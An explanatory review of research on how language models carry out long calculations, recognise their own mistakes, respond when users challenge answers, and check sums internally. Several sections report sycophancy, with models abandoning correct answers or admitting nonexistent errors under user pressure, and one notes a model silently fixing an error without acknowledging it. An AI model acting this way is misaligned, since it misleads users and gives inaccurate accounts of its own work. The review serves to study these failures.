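Newer, much larger models can do a fair amount of mathematics without writing out the steps. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of about 900 fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 90.6% when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

Its score without reasoning rose to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times had the same effect. The score was almost the same whether the prompt described the numbers as space to work on the problem or as a distraction. The rows of dots that Wei and colleagues used in 2022 didn't help their models, so newer models seem able to use extra tokens to calculate in a way that older ones couldn't. The problems involved a lot of arithmetic, and it isn't clear whether extra tokens help with anything else.

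Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested long chains of calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of the corresponding numbers. The model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to work out a method, so the task tests almost only execution.

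Without writing out their steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, couldn't reliably handle more than six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 could handle more than 100. Sinha and colleagues found that the longest list each model got right at least 80% of the time was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

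### How small error rates add up

Why should length matter so much when each step is easy? Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. The probability of getting n steps right is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. To find the length that the model completes half the time, we set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

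| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 90% |

Dividing a model's error rate per step by ten lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. But models with 99% and 99.9% accuracy would look almost equally good on a test of single steps, so Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress.

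The formula assumes a constant error rate and no corrections. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the rate is constant by giving models the words one per turn and asking for the running total each time, without written steps. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, that would mean an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below the model's accuracy at the start.

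The models were getting worse at adding the next number. The researchers scored each turn separately and counted a correct addition to a wrong total as correct, so an earlier wrong total doesn't explain the decline by itself.

### Errors in the context

Sinha and colleagues considered whether the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it explained this. To separate the two effects, they rewrote the model's earlier answers, making every total correct in some runs and inserting a chosen share of errors in others. They then measured accuracy on turn 100.

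Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns in pre-training to continue its context in the most likely way, and they suggest that a context full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

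Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories containing errors. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but did worse when the history contained errors. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuation, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh.

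To test whether models could avoid the problem by checking their work, the researchers told them to verify the last total on every turn, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma 3 models with a chain of thought did better at first. But the checks took so many tokens that the models used up their context window, the maximum amount of text they can take in, and accuracy then fell more steeply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. Since earlier errors hadn't affected the Qwen3 models much anyway, the Gemma result is better evidence of whether self-checks can remove the effect.

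Deleting old turns worked better for Gemma 3 12B. This is possible here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but many tasks aren't like that. Taking a majority vote among several answers on each turn helped only slightly.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text into long tasks and scored the parts of each step separately. The blocks did far more harm to a counter that the models wrote and read back at every step than to the processing within a step. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from having a model execute MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. It sampled each basic operation several times and compared the results to make the arithmetic reliable. According to *Context Injection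 and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the model still made mistakes in tracking the procedure's round number, which it didn't write down.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain the effect of length in another way. They also find that a constant error rate fits the data badly. In their model, attention is slightly imprecise, and the imprecision builds up over a context full of similar tokens such as digits. The model outputs a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, they predict

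accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures the noise, q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. When q is 2, this simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares that case with a constant error rate, with r set to 0.0001 and the constant rate chosen so that the two agree at a length of 100.

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 |
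|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

The accuracy curve stays near 100% and then drops steeply. In tests with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, it fit the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 well in most cases but failed completely in one. The good fits show that a sudden drop in accuracy can come from a gradual build-up of small errors, without any change in how the model approaches the problem, but they don't prove that imprecise attention is the cause.

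### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported such a drop in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) and interpreted it as a limit on reasoning. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. Most of the argument has been about the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

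To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and o3-mini. The reasoning models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, they still failed at about the same size.

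Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, largely written by Claude Opus, that the experiment measured how much the models would write. Some outputs broke off with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Listing the moves for 15 discs would take 32,767 lines. Lawsen instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure.

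The program shows that these models could state the method, perhaps because solutions to this puzzle are common in training data, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out. A shortage of tokens can't explain the failures at eight discs either. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, eight discs take about 2,550 tokens and twelve take about 41,000, while Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes before the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how many tokens they can write.

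Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move with eight discs comes at around move 40. An illegal move at that point isn't just a case of the model stopping early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with 30,000 tokens available, and the models it tested never used them all.

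Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, each starting from where the last one ended. It still failed consistently at around eight discs. They take this as evidence of a weakness in reasoning, but splitting the task only shortens each answer. The full eight-disc solution still needs 255 correct moves, and a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete it only about 8% of the time.

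Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's study knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then failed to execute it. This would explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, because the models already had the right method. Shojaee and colleagues found that result surprising because following an algorithm should be easier than discovering one. *LEAD* (2026) also supplied the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, and accuracy still fell as the solutions got longer.

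Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether choosing tokens at random caused the failures. When DeepSeek-R1 always took the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disc puzzles. With random choice, it solved 18.2% of them but none of the nine-disc puzzles. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not execution errors in general, because the most probable token can still be a wrong move.

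A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures either. If half of the attempts went wrong by move 40, a constant error rate would be about 1.7% per move, and a model would complete the 31 moves for five discs only 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always completed them. It also got past move 100 with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable, even early in the solution.

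Apple's results on another puzzle, River Crossing, are harder to attribute to execution. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and the rules restrict who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, but noted that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves. A model with 99% accuracy per move would get through 11 moves about 90% of the time. Those failures look more like trouble finding a valid plan, which would make them conceptual.

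They don't seem to hold for all reasoning models of the time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with puzzles that use a two-person boat, as Apple's three-pair puzzle does. With a boat for four, it reliably moved as many as 100 pairs, in up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is to plan.

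Apple's results still support the claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in text, even when given the procedure. The Tower of Hanoi results don't show that the models lacked the method. Nobody has fully explained why the models reasoned less near the point of failure. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) has since extended this kind of test to nine puzzles and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro.

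Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that language models can carry out very long procedures when the steps are kept separate. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error, and relatively small models without reasoning were enough. Each call to a model covered one move and included only the information needed for it, so no history of errors could build up. The system discarded answers with warning signs, such as faulty formatting, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes.

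If a model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99% of the time and a move needs a lead of three votes to be chosen, a wrong move is chosen about once in a million decisions. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is still only one in three, but requiring a lead of four votes raises it to about 99%. Sinha and colleagues had gained little from voting, perhaps because all their votes came from models reading the same long and increasingly faulty history.

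Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. It can therefore correct an occasional slip, such as answering 908 for 34 × 27, but not a wrong method that the model usually chooses.

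## Recognising a mistake after it is pointed out

Suppose a model miscalculates 34 × 27 as 908 and answers that the hall has 849 usable seats. The user replies that this is wrong, and the model apologizes, redoes the multiplication and answers 859. The user's reply ended the model's turn, stated that there was an error, and came from someone chatbots tend to agree with. Any of these might have led to the correction, so we can't conclude from it that the model could have caught the error by itself.

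Experiments on this question cover five situations, which give the model different information.

| Situation | Example from the hall problem | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The error is in the model's own turn | The model has written "34 × 27 = 908" and is still writing | Nothing |
| Someone asks for a review | "Check your work" | A reason to look again, though people also ask this about correct work |
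| The error is in the user's turn | The user's message contains "34 × 27 = 908" | A different source, but no hint that anything is wrong |
| The user says there is an error | "That's not right" | A claim that an error exists, which may be false |
| The user says where it is | "Your multiplication is wrong" | The location of the error |

A user who writes "it's 918" goes further still and leaves the model nothing to find.

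### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared errors in the model's own turn with identical errors in the user's turn. Chat software marks the start of each turn to show whose it is, so a researcher can place the same text in either. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 is, followed by "The answer is 3." When this sentence was part of the user's message, the model replied that the answer is 2. When Tsui put it at the start of the model's own turn and let the model continue, the model ended its turn without correcting the error.

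Tsui built three datasets:

- SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as which letter comes after A.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 solutions to GSM8K word problems. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each, which leads to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder mathematical problems, with errors that language models really made.

The mistakes in GSM8K-SC include misreadings of the problem, wrong plans and slips in execution, so the dataset mixes conceptual and computational errors. The results below combine both kinds.

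Another model judged whether each response reached the right final answer. Tsui then calculated the self-correction blind spot, which is the share of a model's ability to fix an error that is lost when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on own error / accuracy on user's error)

Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, training it further on a small set of examples. The fine-tuned model reached the right answer on GSM8K-SC 55.6% of the time when the error was the user's and 36.3% of the time when the error was its own. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy between the two, is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, or about 35%. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.2% and 1.9%, which gives a blind spot of 0.971.

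The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The table shows the models' average accuracy, including in a test where Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
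| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words identifies the error, so the models must already have been able to fix most of these errors. "Wait" still gives the model some information, because in ordinary writing it often comes just before a correction. A model that continues the text in a likely way will therefore tend to write one. Every problem in the three datasets contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon correct work.

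The effect also appeared in two closed models that let outsiders write the start of the model's turn. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models.

### Why the model's own turn makes a difference

Tsui attributes this to how rarely conventional models see corrections in post-training. He counted words such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in eight collections of training examples. In five collections for conventional models, the median example had none and the 95th-percentile example had one. A likely reason is that people who write example answers usually fix their mistakes before anyone else reads them. In OpenThoughts3, whose examples come from a reasoning model, the median was 170.

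To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Over 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, yet the average blind spot on the three datasets fell by 76.0%. Part of that drop is misleading, because the fine-tuned model got worse at fixing the user's errors in two of the datasets. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy on the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. If it had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%. Still, most of the change came from the model fixing more errors in its own turn, where its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

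Tsui also looked for the difference in the activations. He recorded them at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the difference over many problems. He then subtracted this average from the activations at layer 13 while the model processed an error in its own turn. This technique, called steering, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Stronger steering raised accuracy to 31.4%, still less than half the model's accuracy on errors in the user's turn.

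"Wait" seems to work differently from steering, because it hardly moved the activations in Tsui's steering direction. So there are at least two ways to get these models to correct an error they would otherwise leave uncorrected.

Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own turn. The Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% without reasoning, 79.3% with "Wait" and 89.4% with reasoning. A lack of knowledge can't explain the 4.5%, since the same weights scored much higher in the other two conditions.

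### Errors that the models really made

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted into the model's turn in order to compare the same error in both places. It is therefore not an estimate of how often models overlook mistakes they make themselves.

Tsui therefore also took errors that Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the dataset. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of uncorrected errors that a model could fix, because something else might prompt it to fix others.

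Some of these problems were very hard. But when Tsui removed the two collections of olympiad-level problems from one of the datasets, the models still caught only 10.5% to 12.5% of the mistakes.

The gap between injected and natural errors isn't surprising. A model usually gets "1 + 1" right, so it can correct someone who writes 3. A natural error comes from the model's own processing, which may produce the same error again or accept it in someone else's work. A model that adds 34 and 27 because it misunderstood the hall problem could easily accept that step in a user's message. For these small models, moving the error to the user's turn fixes only a small part of the problem.

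### Asking for a review

Tsui's design can't separate the effect of the text's source from that of its position. When the error is in the user's turn, the model starts a new turn of its own, and that alone might help. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating the two. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning, then asked the model to audit that reasoning and identify any wrong result. In other versions, they first repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in a block of stored notes called a memory. The audit request was the same in every version.

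The table shows how often four of the models explicitly identified the claim as wrong, out of 30 arithmetic problems each.

| Model | Audit request only | Claim repeated as user's message | Claim repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% | 93% |

Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which hints at where the error is. But when Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 percentage points, so attention alone doesn't explain the effect. Setting the repeated claim apart with brackets or similar marks, without giving it a new source, raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%. The source matters, but so does presenting the claim as a separate item the model can refer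 to.

General warnings were less effective, and Qwen2.5-72B identified the claim 3.3% of the time when told only that earlier thoughts might contain errors. A later section covers the large literature on review prompts that add no new information.

These percentages measure how often the model said that the claim was wrong, not how often it solved the problem. Qwen2.5-72B often recalculated silently and gave the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Repeating the claim made no statistically significant difference to its final answers. So a model can correct an error without admitting it, and checking only its final answers would lead to a different conclusion from checking for an admission. Chen and colleagues kept only problems on which the model had at first failed to challenge the claim, so the rates don't show how common such failures are.

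### Finding an error and fixing it

An older experiment tested what happens when the location of the error is known. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, including sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. For four of the tasks, people marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly about where it was. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

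Five models then had to find the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.87% of the time, even though people without special training could easily identify these errors.

Tyen and colleagues used the marked locations to test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake without having to find it. A program removed the wrong step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 wrote a new step and continued from there. As a control, they repeated this with randomly chosen steps. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right.

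| Task | Restart at the first wrong step | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing the location of the error clearly helped, and Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding errors is the main bottleneck. But the title's claim that models "can correct" errors is too strong, because most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the exact location. PaLM 2 also received no message about its mistake. The program deleted the wrong step, so the experiment tested only whether the model could get that step right on a new attempt. When a user writes "your multiplication is wrong", however, the wrong step stays in the context.

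PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are long out of date. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested several reasoning models on the same collection and reported signs that they can find and reason about their own errors.

### Whether an admission shows recognition

When a model admits a mistake after a user objects, it may have found the mistake, or it may just be agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a simulated user responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions, so an admission from that model is almost no evidence that its answer was wrong.

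A study therefore has to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones, and report two rates:

- The fixed rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after the challenge.
- The spoiled rate is the share of right answers that become wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user then challenges every answer. The model fixes 12 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 24 of the 80 right ones, so the fixed rate is 60% and the spoiled rate is 30%. The model now has 80 − 24 + 12 = 68 right answers, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 68%.

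This model does respond differently to right and wrong answers, since it is twice as likely to fix a wrong one as to spoil a right one. It still loses accuracy because it had four times as many right answers to spoil. If *a* is the accuracy before the challenge, *f* the fixed rate and *s* the spoiled rate, then

accuracy after the challenge = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

and accuracy rises only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). For a model that starts at 80%, the fixed rate has to be more than four times the spoiled rate. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 30% would rise to 63%. A change in accuracy alone therefore can't show how well a model tells its right answers from its wrong ones.

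Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged the answers ten models gave on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. All ten changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Laban and colleagues attribute this to the models being less certain of their wrong answers, but a model can be uncertain of an answer without finding an error in it.

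The wording of the challenge greatly affected how often the models changed their answers. They did so 23.5% of the time after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57.3% of the time after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Neither challenge contains any information about the question, so new information can't explain the difference.

### Challenges to newer models

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four newer models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. After each answer, they replied "Are you sure?" in one copy of the conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. Their counts give the following rates.

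| Model | First answers right | "Are you sure?": fixed | "Are you sure?": spoiled | "You are wrong!": fixed | "You are wrong!": spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 of 31 (23%) | 2 of 169 (1%) | 11 of 31 (35%) | 14 of 169 (8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 of 67 (9%) | 72 of 133 (54%) | 11 of 67 (16%) | 30 of 133 (23%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 of 69 (14%) | 9 of 131 (7%) | 11 of 69 (16%) | 93 of 131 (71%) |
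| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 of 127 (9%) | 6 of 73 (8%) | 18 of 127 (14%) | 14 of 73 (19%) |

GPT-5.2 changed about half of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" but far fewer when told "You are wrong!", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. It's hard to see how checking the answer could produce either pattern, because the answer was the same in both conversations.

Gemini 3 Pro was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When told it was wrong, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 8% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its number of right answers still fell from 169 to 166, because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

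The two rates aren't fully comparable, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer may just produce another wrong one. Claude may have given up its wrong answers as readily as its right ones and then failed to find the correct ones. A low rate of corrected answers can therefore reflect difficulty solving the problem as well as a failure to notice the error. Saadat and Nemzer also didn't test what happened when the model answered again without being challenged, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between attempts.

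In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested small open models on questions with short factual answers, and separated the user's objection from any answer the user supplies. Of 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after answering twice, asking again, up to a fifth turn, fixed two, and starting a new conversation fixed none. When the user stated the right answer, the model adopted it 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the phrasing. But a plausible wrong answer from the user also turned many right answers into wrong ones. So if a user writes "it's 918", the model's agreement is very weak evidence that it has found its mistake.

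In Tran's tests, objections that didn't supply an answer made models change some right answers to wrong ones, but fixed very few wrong answers. This may be partly because the questions were factual. Trying again can correct a miscalculation of 34 × 27, but it can't supply a name the model doesn't know. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found a similar imbalance when the pressure came from other models' answers. When the other models all gave the same wrong answer, the share of right answers spoiled rose much more than the share of wrong answers fixed did when they all gave the right one.

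### Training models to stand firm

Training models to keep their answers when users object can backfire, and Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) show why in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They tested four small open models with two kinds of message. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the other, the user provided a reference note that supported the right answer. For a set of numerical word problems, the note was a worked solution written by a person.

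| Model, on the word problems | Right answers spoiled by pressure | Wrong answers fixed with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.9% | 67.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B accepts nearly every correction, valid or not, so it looks like the better model if we measure only how often it accepts valid ones.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's spoiled rate by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the fixed rate by about 50 points when the model received good evidence. A model that never changed its answers would have a spoiled rate of zero but would also ignore every valid correction. Training the models both to keep right answers and to accept valid corrections reduced this trade-off but did not always remove it.

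### Recalculating or giving in

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). They tested eleven closed models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly without reasoning. For every challenge, they also ran the same conversation without it, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

Most of the questions were moral ones, with no assumed right answer. On these, models differed in whether they were swayed more by a user who stated the opposite opinion or by one who merely questioned the answer. The share of answers Claude Sonnet 5 changed rose by 25.5 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident opposite opinion, but by only 4.0 points after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect, at 21.7 points against 13.1 for the opposite opinion. Neither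 had a measurable effect on Opus 5's answers.

Six of the models also did an arithmetic task in which they had to update two counters by a fixed rule for several rounds and then say whether one had passed a threshold. Since there are only two possible answers, switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one, which removes the imbalance in Saadat and Nemzer's rates.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to challenges by recalculating. Without a challenge, 15% of its replies contained visible calculation. Under four of the six polite challenges, this rose to between 70% and 91%, and roughly nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. The model gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 65 after a mild challenge.

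Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 98% of the time when the user stated the opposite opinion and the model replied without visible calculation. Overall, it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 both change their answers a lot when users object, but only Sonnet 4.6's changes are good evidence of a mistake in the original answer. The newer Sonnet 5 also shifted on this task, by 45.8 points when the user stated the opposite opinion.

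Huang and Zhang also replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a full written calculation, either correct or with an error in one round. Under two wordings of the user's challenge, the model abandoned the correct calculation in 6% and 4% of its replies and corrected the faulty one in 57% and 38%, so it could often tell the two apart once the user objected. But it gave up a wrong answer less readily when the earlier turn contained a full faulty calculation than when it stated only a wrong value and conclusion. It is less certain that a correct calculation made the model more likely to keep a right answer, because this effect was unclear on a new set of problems.

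## What happens inside a model when it checks a sum

A written calculation can be wrong but internally consistent, like the hall solution that subtracts 59 from 908 and gets 849. A check that only looks for contradictions between lines will pass the whole solution. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that four small models check simple sums in roughly this way, and traced the check to particular parts of the network.

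### Jane's apples

The four models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, its mathematical version Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short word problem and a solution, and ended with "The above reasoning is", so the model's next token was its verdict. The researchers wrote eight templates and filled them with names, objects and pairs of single-digit numbers with two-digit sums.

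Suppose Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. A correct solution is "5 + 8 = 13. Jane has 13 apples." The researchers could put a wrong number, say 16, in the sum, in the final sentence or in both. They paired each faulty solution with a correct one and counted the pair as a success only if the model judged both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | "5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples" | "5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples" | "5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples" |
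|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The models usually caught the error when the two numbers disagreed, but mostly missed it when both were 16. Three of the scores in the last column are well below 25%, so those models weren't just guessing. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, was strongly biased toward calling these faulty solutions valid. Yet all four models always got the sum right when completing it themselves, so an inability to add doesn't explain why they missed the error.

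### Heads that compare two numbers

An attention block contains several parallel attention heads, each bringing in different information from earlier tokens. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between heads and other components that reproduces the model's behavior on a task. They estimated how strongly each connection affected the choice between "valid" and "invalid", then added connections, starting with the most influential, until the circuit's preference between the two words matched the full model's to within 1%. The circuit for each template contained less than 0.1% of the model's connections. Most of the connections in these circuits were in the middle layers, at the number in the final sentence.

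Some of the heads in these circuits, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, respond to whether two written numbers match. One is in layer 12 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If a solution contains 5 + 8 = 16 but its final sentence gives 13, this head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 16, it links both pairs of digits, just as it does when both are 13, the correct answer. Consistency heads compare the written numbers without adding 5 and 8, so they can't distinguish a correct solution from one that repeats the same wrong number.

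To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B solutions with 16 in both places. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions in which only the sum was wrong. The model then caught many more of the errors, even though the two numbers in the text still matched. The other three models also improved significantly. But the researchers multiplied the substituted patterns by more than three, so the test shows that these heads can control the verdict, but not how much they normally contribute to it.

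Self-verification can also depend on a few attention heads in a model that writes out its reasoning. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), switching off as few as three heads disabled self-verification, and the model kept producing tokens indefinitely.

### A result that arrives too late

Qwen2.5-1.5B can compute 13, but it seems to do so too late to compare it with the written 16. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the activations at each layer. The probes succeeded only in layers above those where the consistency heads compare the numbers. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that the answer to a sum appears late in Llama-3 8B.

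Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A head in layer 12 can read what earlier tokens' vectors contained when they reached that layer, but not what later layers added to them. The model computes the 13 in layers after the ones that make the comparison, so the comparison can't use it.

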